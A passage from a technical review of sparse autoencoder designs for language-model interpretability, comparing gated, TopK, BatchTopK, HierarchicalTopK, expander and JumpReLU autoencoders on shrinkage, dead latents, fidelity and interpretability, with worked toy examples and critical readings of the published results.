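
To measure shrinkage, they asked what number γ one should divide the reconstructions by to minimise the squared error. The answer is

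γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

where E[ ] is an average over activations. A γ of 1 means no bias, and a γ below 1 means that the reconstructions are too small. Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x directly would be misleading, because even the best imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input. In the earlier toy example, the input (3, 5) has length 5.83 and its best one-latent reconstruction has length 5.8, with γ = 1. The shrunken version, with the latent at 4, has γ = 0.69.

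On GELU-1L, γ was about 1 for gated autoencoders at every sparsity, while for baselines it was below 1 and fell further as λ rose. In the residual stream of Gemma-7B at layer 20, the baseline with 10.4 active latents had a γ of 0.77, so its reconstructions should have been about 29% larger. The gated autoencoder with 10.0 active latents had a γ of 1.003. A few runs of both designs had γ above 2 because of unstable training rather than shrinkage.

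### Where the improvement comes from

Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of the gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze trained baseline autoencoders for GELU-1L and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's size. This removed the shrinkage but improved fidelity only a little, leaving it well below that of gated autoencoders with the same dictionary size. They conclude that gated training also finds better encoder and decoder directions. Similarly, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder of a ReLU autoencoder fixed and re-optimised the latent values. The values rose on average, as expected after shrinkage, but the correction closed only part of the gap to their TopK design.

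To test the dictionaries separately from the encoders, the team also replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step method of choosing latents that is much better at finding sparse reconstructions. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most sparsity levels. But the best baseline dictionary, from an autoencoder with about 99 active latents, was comparable to the best gated one, from an autoencoder with about 20. Replacing the encoder also helped the gated autoencoder much less than the baseline. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the encoder, and baseline training seems to damage the dictionary mainly when the penalty is strong.

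They also removed parts of the method one at a time, again on GELU-1L:

| Change | Effect on the frontier |
|---|---|
| Unfreeze the decoder in the auxiliary term | Worse |
| Remove the scale rᵢ, so the paths differ only by an offset | Slightly worse |
| Give the two paths separate encoder matrices | Slightly worse, despite many more parameters |

The paper concludes that every key part is necessary for strong performance, but this is too strong for the scale rᵢ, since removing it reduced performance only slightly.

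Some of the improvement may have a simpler explanation. Baseline autoencoders tend to have many barely active latents, which add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Setting these to zero after training might move the baseline's frontier much closer to the gated one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it. Their experiment with new scales and offsets doesn't settle the question, because it left the choice of active latents unchanged.

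### The interpretability study

A more faithful autoencoder would be little use if people could no longer understand its latents, so the team ran a small study that they call double-blind. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, half from each design. Each rater was either an author of the paper or a colleague with experience of the task. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing the design, layer or site in the model each came from, except that, because of a bug, they rated Gemma's attention latents separately. For each latent, they looked for an explanation of the texts that activated it most, then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

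With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether gated latents are more interpretable gave p = 0.06, so the study did not establish a difference, though it makes a substantial loss of interpretability unlikely. The difference was 0.40 for MLP outputs (p = 0.003), 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream. Because the study compared three places with so few latents in each, the MLP result would need replication. The peer-reviewed version adds that latents people find interpretable may still be a poor guide to the directions the model uses in its computation.

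### How much fidelity the design gained

The loss gaps below come from the paper's detailed results, for pairs of autoencoders with similar L0:

| Place | Baseline L0 | Baseline loss gap | Gated L0 | Gated loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 13 | 29.5 | 0.358 | 31.8 | 0.106 |
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 27.8 | 0.486 | 28.0 | 0.251 |
| Gemma-7B, MLP output, layer 20 | 24.5 | 0.025 | 24.4 | 0.018 |
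| Gemma-7B, attention output, layer 20 | 25.1 | 0.005 | 22.8 | 0.004 |
| Pythia-2.8B, residual stream, layer 12 | 52.1 | 0.318 | 52.8 | 0.156 |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output, layer 16 | 22.0 | 0.012 | 21.9 | 0.010 |

In the three residual-stream pairs, the gated design cuts the loss gap by 48% to 70%. It can also match the baseline's loss gap with fewer active latents. At layer 20 of Gemma, both have a loss gap of 0.487, with 12.3 active latents in the gated autoencoder and 27.8 in the baseline.

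Some of this improvement comes from latents staying alive. In the layer 13 comparison, 99% of the gated latents were alive, but only 65% of the baseline's were. Layer 20 is a cleaner test because one baseline there kept 99.9% of its latents alive. That baseline had a loss gap of 0.350 with 46.4 active latents, while the gated autoencoder had a gap of only 0.251 with 28.0, so the difference in live latents cannot explain all of the improvement.

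The same improvement looks minor when measured by loss recovered. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 20 raises Gemma's loss to 19.6, so cutting the loss gap from 0.486 to 0.251 moves the score only from 97.2% to 98.5%.

The gated design has since become a common baseline for newer designs, according to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Its loss gap remained considerable even at much higher L0. At layer 20 of Gemma, the gap was 0.071 with 123 active latents and 0.060 with 212, although 45% of the latents in the second autoencoder were dead.

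## TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders

The gated design kept the L1 penalty but confined it to the choice of latents. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK autoencoder computes a value for every latent, known as its pre-activation, then keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

The decoder is the same as in the baseline. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², plus a small extra term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the TopK rule in 2013, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to language models.

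### Choosing latents by rank

Take an autoencoder with five latents whose directions have length one and lie at right angles to each other. Let the encoder weights equal the directions and let b be zero, so that each pre-activation is exactly the right value for its latent. (With more latents than dimensions this would be impossible, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The table shows two tokens with k = 2, and what an L1 penalty would do to the first of them:

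| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, pre-activations | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | |
| Token A, TopK | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Token A, L1 penalty with λ = 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.52 |
| Token B, pre-activations | 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Token B, TopK | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 |

The L1 penalty needs a λ of 1.8 to switch off latent 5 on token A, and this also subtracts 0.9 from each of the two latents that stay active. TopK switches off the same latents and leaves the other two at their correct values. Its selection rule guarantees sparsity, so the loss needs no term that pushes values down, and there is no shrinkage. When Gao and colleagues re-optimised the latent values of trained autoencoders, the values rose on average for ReLU autoencoders but not for TopK ones. The TopK reconstructions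 still improved, so the encoder does not find the best latent values.

The rule also fixes L0 in advance, which λ cannot do. A researcher who wants 32 active latents sets k to 32.

TopK is equivalent to applying a threshold that varies by token. On token A, any threshold between 0.9 and 1.7 would select the same two latents, while on token B the threshold would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2. As a result, one of the two latents TopK keeps on token B barely matters, while on token A it drops a latent that does matter.

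### Keeping latents alive

A latent outside the top k adds nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. If it is never in the top k on any token, training cannot revive it. Gao and colleagues use two remedies.

One way to reduce the number of dead latents is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent then starts out responding to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction, although the two directions can diverge during training. On GPT-2 small, this initialisation also substantially reduced the reconstruction error.

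The other remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. During training, the autoencoder's code flags dead latents. For each token, it takes the part of the activation that the live latents failed to reconstruct, e = x − x̂, and reconstructs it from the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. Calling that second reconstruction ê, the full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

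where α is typically 1/32. Dead latents thus receive a gradient towards whatever the live ones are missing. This adds about 10% to the cost of training.

With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Without them, up to 90% were dead in an autoencoder with 2 million latents trained on GPT-2 small, so this is not a controlled comparison. Gao and colleagues also tried the remedies separately and together on GPT-2 small, and they attribute most of the reduction there to the combination.

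### The comparisons on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with three other designs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small: the standard ReLU autoencoder, the gated autoencoder and ProLU, a design by Glen Taggart that zeroes every latent below a learned threshold. With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and similar error to the gated autoencoder. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over ReLU grew as the number of latents increased.

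The competing autoencoders had few dead latents, generally no more than the TopK ones, so dead latents do not explain these results. Gao and colleagues also searched over learning rates and penalty strengths for each competitor, which makes it less likely that TopK did better only because the others were badly tuned.

TopK's advantage was larger on the language model's loss than on reconstruction error. With 131,072 latents, it had the best trade-off between L0 and loss of all the designs, including gated. At an L0 of 128, a TopK autoencoder also raised the language model's loss less than another design with the same reconstruction error. Runs on GPT-4 showed the same pattern, though Gao and colleagues are less confident in those results.

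TopK latents were also easier to describe than ReLU latents. Gao and colleagues used Neuron to Graph, a tool that summarises the texts that activate a latent as short token patterns with wildcards. At similar L0, these patterns matched a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false positives. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK removes many weak, spurious activations.

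With a larger k, and so less sparsity, token patterns described the latents less well, but the best single latent for a known concept, such as the sentiment of a text, usually predicted that concept better. Removing one latent also affected fewer of the model's output tokens. Both gains reversed at k = 512, which is close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

### Training on GPT-4

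Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network because they wanted a layer that holds many features but has not yet specialised in predicting the next token. Each text was only 64 tokens long, which they concede may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

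The run used batches of 131,072 tokens, which implies about 305,000 training steps, and the team split the autoencoder 512 ways across processors. Few latents are active at once, so most of the calculations can skip the zeros. Only the encoder's forward pass has to process every latent, so in theory training can be up to six times as efficient as it would be without skipping.

Even so, the team lacked the resources to train this autoencoder to convergence. In their smaller GPT-4 runs, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.65, so each doubling of the dictionary required about 57% more tokens. With this autoencoder, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model with 10% of its compute. More training would presumably have raised that figure, but the results do not show by how much. Many of the autoencoder's latents were also hard to interpret on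 randomly chosen activations.

### Sharing the budget across a batch

Gao and colleagues name the fixed k as a limitation of their design, since some tokens probably need more latents than others. They would have preferred to constrain only the average number of active latents per token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) do this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch, however they are distributed among the tokens. The rest of the method, including the auxiliary loss, stays the same.

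In the toy example, tokens A and B share a budget of four latents. The four largest pre-activations are 3.0, 2.1, 1.7 and 0.9, so token A gets three and token B gets one. The average L0 is still 2, but the total squared error falls from 0.91 to 0.14.

*Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference between the two rules in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which here act as penalties for activating a latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token. In the example, it keeps token B's second latent, which reduces squared error by only 0.04, and drops token A's third, which would reduce it by 0.81. BatchTopK has one multiplier for the whole batch, so it keeps the latents that reduce the error most across all tokens.

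Pooling would be awkward once training is over, because the latents active on one text would depend on which other texts happened to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the pooled selection with a fixed threshold, the same for every latent:

θ = average over batches of the smallest positive latent value in the batch

In the toy batch this value is 0.9. An earlier post about the method, *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, reports that the threshold worked slightly better than the pooled selection. The post's explanation is that each batch's cut-off is a noisy estimate of the same threshold.

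Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on a billion tokens each, at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. On GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 32, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and a smaller loss gap than TopK for most dictionary sizes between 3,072 and 24,576 latents. It also beat TopK at all three values of k on both models. The paper plots these gains without giving numbers, so the evidence supports a consistent improvement but not a particular size.

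BatchTopK had mixed results against JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had both lower reconstruction error and a smaller loss gap. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstruction error was lower at every k, but its loss gap was smaller only at k = 16, so the two measures again ranked the designs differently.

The number of active latents in the trained BatchTopK autoencoder ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The lowest counts came from the token that marks the start of a text, where the model has nothing to represent yet. TopK would use all 32 of its latents there. This difference can explain little of BatchTopK's gain over TopK, because the texts were 128 tokens long and saving 31 latents on the first token frees only about a quarter of a latent for each of the others. Most of the gain must come from differences between ordinary tokens.

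The earlier post was based on a single set of runs on GPT-2 small and warned that the result might be a fluke. The paper's results on Gemma make that less likely. Later researchers have adopted the method. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its autoencoders.

### Changing k after training

Because a TopK autoencoder ranks its latents, k can be changed after training. Gao and colleagues found that raising k slightly above its training value reduced the reconstruction error a little, but raising it further made the error substantially worse. The effect on the language model's loss was milder. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k. A likely reason is that latents ranked below k add nothing to the reconstruction during training, so training does not correct their values on those tokens.

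Their own fix, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction error at a larger k to the loss, for example the error at 4k with a weight of one-eighth. The autoencoder then works at every k they tested, but is slightly worse at the original k.

In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues found that removing weak activations after training sometimes improves the standard autoencoder, a possibility the gated paper left open. Training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold could give a better result than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. Part of the advantage of newer designs over the ReLU baseline may therefore be available without retraining.

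Researchers disagree on whether one selection rule can replace another at the same L0. The BatchTopK post reports poor performance on GPT-2 small when BatchTopK was applied to an autoencoder trained with TopK, or the reverse, and concludes that the rule matters mainly through its effect on training. But Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, saw little harm when they replaced TopK with a fixed threshold on Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 64, explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, fell from 0.858 to 0.851. The experiments used different models and slightly different replacements, so the conflict remains unresolved.

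Lowering k after training also leaves much of the dictionary almost unused. Balagansky and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 128, then reduced k to 64 and 32. Many latents then activated less than once in 100,000 tokens. These latents had seldom ranked near the top, so a smaller k excluded them on nearly every token.

Their design, HierarchicalTopK, trains for every value of k up to a maximum K. It sorts the active latents by size, reconstructs the activation from the largest one, then from the largest two, and so on, and averages the errors:

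loss = (1/K) × (‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖²)

Here x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j largest latents. For token A with K = 3, the errors are 3.79, 0.90 and 0.09, and the loss is their average, 1.59. Each latent now has to be useful at its own rank, regardless of the latents ranked below it. Each reconstruction adds a single term to the previous one, so the extra computation is small. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for ordinary TopK with equally optimised code.

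Balagansky and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and K = 128. Their single autoencoder matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128. The BatchTopK autoencoder trained at k = 128 kept improving beyond 128 latents, up to about 512. The team attributes this to the number of latents varying from token to token during its training.

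HierarchicalTopK latents also scored almost as high on an automated interpretability test with 128 active as with 32. For the other two designs, the autoencoders trained with more active latents scored lower. If this result holds up, it weakens one reason for preferring very low L0. The evidence comes from only one language model, and no people rated the latents.

### Redundant latents

A sparse autoencoder can have low reconstruction error and still use its dictionary poorly. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that TopK autoencoders rely on a small set of nearly identical latents and leave much of the dictionary unused. They compare TopK with their own design, the adaptive elastic net, which returns to the L1 penalty but weights it separately for each latent and adds a small penalty on squared values. They also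 measure coherence, the cosine similarity between the directions of different latents.

| Model and approximate L0 | Design | Explained variance | Dead latents | Coherence, 90th percentile | Coherence, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 32 | TopK | 0.760 | 13.9% | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | Adaptive elastic net | 0.719 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | TopK | 0.505 | 88.0% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
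| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | Adaptive elastic net | 0.199 | 55.4% | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | TopK | 0.656 | 80.3% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | Adaptive elastic net | 0.469 | 39.3% | 0.22 | 0.99 |

The dead latents are weak evidence about TopK as researchers normally use it. Chaudhry and colleagues left out the auxiliary loss to compare designs without special remedies, and they used a generic weight initialisation instead of starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, they also trained for only about 400 million tokens, a hundredth of the GPT-4 run. Given the earlier ablation on GPT-2 small, the 80–88% share of dead latents on Llama is to be expected.

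On Pythia-70M with 128 active latents, the most active tenth of TopK latents accounted for 86% of all latent activations, compared with 48% for the adaptive elastic net. Only 12% of the TopK latents were dead in that setting, so dead latents cannot be the main cause of this concentration. Some concentration is natural because grammatical patterns occur constantly in text, while a particular person's name may occur once in millions of tokens. The right amount is unknown, and activity could also be spread too evenly.

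The coherence results are weak evidence that TopK latents are redundant. The maximum of 1.00 on Llama shows that at least two TopK latents share a direction, but it describes only the most similar pair, and the adaptive elastic net reaches 0.99 with 128 active latents. At the 90th percentile, TopK has a lower value than the adaptive elastic net on Pythia and a higher one on Llama. Chaudhry and colleagues count TopK as worse in both cases because they treat higher values as better on Pythia and lower values as better on Llama. Balagansky and colleagues provide better evidence of redundancy. They found that the directions in a TopK reconstruction become more similar towards the lower-ranked latents, whereas with HierarchicalTopK they become less similar.

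The proposed alternative, the adaptive elastic net, gives up a lot of fidelity. On Llama, it explains less variance with about 126 active latents than TopK does with 32. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute its more even use of latents to a heavier penalty on frequently active ones, but their formula gives those latents the smaller penalty.

### Smaller decoders

A TopK dictionary takes up a lot of storage because each latent's direction has as many entries as the activation. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) keeps the number of latents and k the same but allows each direction only d non-zero entries, in random positions fixed before training. The encoder reuses the decoder's weights, so it needs no separate matrix. The name comes from expander graphs, in which any small group of nodes connects to many different neighbours. Similarly, a small group of latents should affect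 many different entries of the activation, which makes it easier to identify the latents that produced the activation.

Layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048-dimensional activations, so an ordinary decoder with 16,384 latents has 33.6 million learned values. With d = 7, the decoder has 114,688, or 293 times fewer. Mendoza-Smith reports that this smaller version has a loss recovered score of 0.828, which is 84% of the ordinary autoencoder's 0.983. At layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B, it scores 0.608, only 63% of the ordinary autoencoder's 0.958.

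These percentages make the drop in fidelity look small, as loss recovered does in general. On Qwen, the shortfall from a perfect score grows from 0.017 to 0.172, so the loss gap is ten times as large. On Llama, it is about nine times as large. Allowing 102 non-zero entries per direction still cuts storage by a factor of 20, but the loss gap on Qwen is almost five times that of the ordinary autoencoder.

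Part of this loss comes from the encoder. Mendoza-Smith replaced it with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit the remaining error and readjusts all the chosen values after each pick. With d = 7, this raised the loss recovered from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama. It processed about 13,000 tokens per second, against the trained encoder's 1.8 million, so it suits offline analysis better than live use.

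Interpretability also fell when latents had very few non-zero entries. On Pythia-70M, two language models rated how coherent the latents' meanings were on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary latents averaged 3.59 and those with 200 non-zero entries out of 512 averaged 3.72, a difference within the margin of error. Latents with only seven non-zero entries averaged 2.83.

Using fewer latents with ordinary directions also saves storage. On both larger models, this gave better loss recovered for the same number of decoder values when the trained encoders computed the latent activations. On Llama, 240 ordinary latents scored 0.767, while 16,384 latents with 30 non-zero entries each scored 0.707. Replacing the encoders with matching pursuit reduced the difference to less than 0.01. But 240 directions cannot span a 2,048-dimensional activation space, let alone separate more features than the space has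 dimensions, so the smaller dictionary scores better at the expense of representing superposition.

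## JumpReLU autoencoders

In July 2024, much of the team behind the gated design published a simpler one. *Jumping Ahead* replaces the gated encoder's two paths with a single activation function, JumpReLU, and penalizes L0 directly during training instead of using L1 as a proxy.

### One threshold for each latent

Write aᵢ for the pre-activation of latent i. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ, which training adjusts, and computes

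zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The JumpReLU function predates its use in sparse autoencoders. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney named it in 2019, in work on defending neural networks against adversarial attacks.

As in Nanda's toy case for the gated design, a separate threshold screens out false positives without shrinking the correct values. Suppose a latent has these pre-activations on four tokens, and that they are correct whenever the feature is present:

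| Feature present? | Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU, offset lowered by 1 | JumpReLU, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Yes | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| No | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| No | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a plain ReLU, the latent is active on the third token, where the feature is absent. Lowering the offset removes this false positive but reduces both correct values by 1. JumpReLU avoids both errors, but it sets the latent to zero when the feature is present too weakly to reach the threshold.

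Rajamanoharan and colleagues also derived the threshold at which a gated encoder with shared weights matches JumpReLU. For one latent, let s be the product of its encoder weights with x − b. The gate is open when s + c > 0, and the size is eʳs + c′. The gate therefore opens exactly when the size exceeds

θ = c′ − eʳc

With r = 0, c = −1 and c′ = 0, the threshold θ is 1, as in the table. If θ is negative, the encoder behaves like a plain ReLU. JumpReLU stores θ directly, so the designs differ mainly in how they learn θ.

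### Why the average loss has a slope

The JumpReLU loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

On any single batch, this loss is constant in the thresholds except where it jumps, so its gradient with respect to them is zero everywhere else. The gate in the gated design has the same problem.

Averaged over all the text the model might process, the loss behaves differently. Pre-activations then fill a continuous range, so each small rise in θ switches off a small share of activations and the average loss changes smoothly. *Jumping Ahead* derives its gradient:

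d(expected loss)/dθᵢ = (Bᵢ − λ) × ρᵢ(θᵢ)

The last factor, ρᵢ(θᵢ), is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at the threshold. It measures how common borderline tokens are, since moving a threshold has little effect if few pre-activations lie near it. Bᵢ is the average reduction in squared error from having the latent active on those borderline tokens. If e is the part of the activation that the other active latents leave unexplained, and dᵢ is the latent's direction, then

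Bᵢ = average of 2θᵢ(dᵢ · e) − θᵢ²

The remaining term, λ, is the penalty avoided by switching the latent off. Gradient descent lowers the threshold, letting more activations through, if borderline activations reduce the squared error by more than λ, and raises it if they reduce the error by less. The threshold settles where one more activation would reduce the squared error by exactly λ.

In the five-latent example used for TopK, the directions are at right angles and each pre-activation is exactly right. A borderline activation therefore reduces the error by θ², so the threshold settles at √λ. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. Token A keeps 2.1, 1.7 and 0.9, and token B keeps only 3.0. BatchTopK keeps the same activations with an average budget of two. An L1 penalty strong enough to select these activations would also reduce each of them by 0.3.

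The directions in real dictionaries overlap, so latents need different thresholds. Suppose that half of a latent's pre-activations near 1 are false positives, on tokens where other latents already explain everything along its direction. Activating the latent then adds about 1 to the squared error on those tokens and removes about 1 on the others. The average benefit is zero, so the latent's threshold rises, even if a threshold of 0.71 suits every other latent. BatchTopK cannot make this adjustment because it applies one threshold to the whole dictionary.

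### Estimating the slope from a batch

Almost no pre-activation in a batch equals the threshold exactly. The team therefore uses those within a narrow window of width ε centred on it. For a batch of N tokens, the estimated gradient is

(1/(Nε)) × Σ (2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂) − λ)

where the sum covers only the tokens inside the window. The first term inside the brackets estimates the benefit of the latent on each token. The team used ε = 0.001, after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of one, and batches of 4,096 tokens. Nε is then about 4.1, so each token inside the window contributes about a quarter of its bracketed value.

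Training software computes gradients by combining the derivatives of individual operations. To make it produce this estimate, the team keeps the exact JumpReLU function in the forward pass but substitutes other derivatives in the backward pass. Inside the window, the derivative with respect to θ is −1/ε for the step that counts an active latent and −θ/ε for the latent's value. Both are zero outside the window. Researchers often use this technique, called a straight-through estimator, simply because it works, but here the team proved that the substituted derivatives give the window estimate of the true gradient.

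The width of the window matters much more than its shape. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that a window that is too wide gives steady but biased estimates, and the resulting autoencoders are sparse but less faithful than they could be. If the window is too narrow, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds do not train and the autoencoder never becomes sparse. Changing the window's shape, for example from a rectangle to a smooth Gaussian, gave similar results.

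Even at the chosen width, very few pre-activations fall inside the window in a given batch. A member of the team, replying to questions on its announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, explained that each step moves the threshold only slightly, so the noise averages out over many steps. Larger batches did not seem to help much, but he suspected that a separate width for each latent would help, because a single width is probably too narrow for some latents and too wide for others.

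The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder weights, dictionary and offsets learn from the reconstruction error alone, so the penalty doesn't shrink the values of active latents. The same team member recalled that replacing L0 with L1 while keeping JumpReLU gave a worse frontier, not significantly better than the gated design's. This suggests the penalty accounts for much of the improvement over gated autoencoders, since both designs can represent the same encoder.

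Researchers can also aim for a particular L0, as they can with TopK. *Jumping Ahead* does this by replacing the penalty with λ(‖z‖₀/target − 1)². On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the resulting autoencoders came close to their target L0 and traded off sparsity and fidelity about as well as the standard version.

### The comparison with Gated and TopK

The team trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B. Each had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point all had converged. The team compared them on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31.

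At any given L0, JumpReLU had a smaller loss gap than the gated design and matched or slightly beat TopK. All three designs had the same dictionary size, which favours the gated design because its training steps take more compute. JumpReLU also avoids the partial sort that TopK needs, although the team used a faster, approximate version of that sort.

The paper shows the loss gaps only as curves. Its authors call JumpReLU a "mild improvement", and their announcement describes it as "(narrowly) state of the art". They tested one model in detail but mention similar preliminary results on Pythia.

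For the size of the gain in numbers, the best evidence comes from a smaller model. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, measured the autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues had released for layer 8 of Pythia-160M. These have 4,096 latents:

| Design | L0 | Live latents | Squared error × 100 | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 76.2% | 2.60 | 0.404 |
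| JumpReLU | 155 | 81.0% | 1.34 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 99.5% | 1.30 | 0.125 |

JumpReLU's loss gap is 71% smaller than ReLU's, though part of this comes from its higher L0. It is only 7% smaller than TopK's, and TopK has the lower squared error. For a weak model with an original loss of 3.3, the Chinchilla conversion would give about 23% compute recovered for ReLU, 64% for JumpReLU and 61% for TopK. Using Pythia's actual loss would change these figures, but the difference between ReLU and either newer design would still be far larger than the difference between JumpReLU and TopK.

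This pattern fits a comment Anthropic's interpretability team made in June 2024, before JumpReLU appeared, that the newer designs improve mainly by reducing shrinkage. Once one design has reduced it, the next has less to gain. But the earlier experiments on gated autoencoders complicate this explanation, because correcting shrunken values after training recovered little of the improvement.

The Pythia comparison may understate what JumpReLU can do, because JumpReLU can be slow to train and the Pythia autoencoders were trained on only about 500 million tokens, one-sixteenth of the amount used on Gemma.

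### Latents that are active too often

JumpReLU autoencoders have more latents that activate on over 10% of tokens than gated ones do. At a cut-off of 1%, the comparison is mixed, and gated autoencoders with higher L0 can have considerably more. TopK has at least as many very frequent latents as JumpReLU. These latents make up less than 0.06% of a JumpReLU dictionary (fewer than 80 of 131,000), but that percentage understates their share of the active latents. Seventy-five latents that each activate on at least 10% of tokens would account for at least 7.5 of the active latents on an average token. The team found very frequent latents less interpretable than others, although they became easier to interpret in sparser autoencoders.

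In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same group at Google DeepMind, traced the problem to the L0 penalty. L0 is the sum of the latents' activation frequencies, so it does not depend on how evenly those frequencies are spread. One latent active on 19% of tokens and another on 1% incur the same penalty as two latents active on 10% each. If a very frequent latent helps reconstruction, the penalty therefore creates little pressure to split it into less frequent ones.

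They added a term for the square of each latent's frequency. If fᵢ is the frequency of latent i and s sets the scale at which the extra term takes over, the penalty is proportional to

Σ (fᵢ + fᵢ²/s)

With s = 0.1, the penalty on a latent active on 1% of tokens is only 10% higher than under the plain L0 penalty, but the penalty on one active on half of all tokens is six times as high. On layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the modified penalty removed most of the very frequently active latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution much as it was. Reconstruction error rose slightly at a given L0, but the autoencoders still compared favourably with gated and TopK ones.

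*Jumping Ahead* raises the possibility that gated autoencoders might already be close to the best frontier available without very frequent latents, in which case JumpReLU's advantage over them would depend on those latents. But the modified penalty preserved most of the advantage without such latents, at least at that one layer.

Removing these latents may still be a mistake. Smith and colleagues warn that the new penalty might only split each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that most high-frequency latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. The individual latents changed between training runs with different random starting points, but the space they spanned stayed the same. This suggests that the model uses a few dimensions on nearly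 every token, with both positive and negative values. Latents cannot go below zero, so an autoencoder needs two of them to cover each such dimension.

### The interpretability ratings

Two studies in *Jumping Ahead* compared the interpretability of the three designs. In one, five people each rated one latent from each of 81 autoencoders, giving 135 ratings per design. They judged whether each latent mostly responded to a single concept, and all three designs received similar ratings.

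In the other test, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent from example texts, then used it to predict how strongly the latent would activate on each token. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for the gated design, but this difference was far smaller than the variation among latents within each design. The predictions were tested on the same texts used to write the explanations, so the scores do not show whether the explanations would hold on new text.

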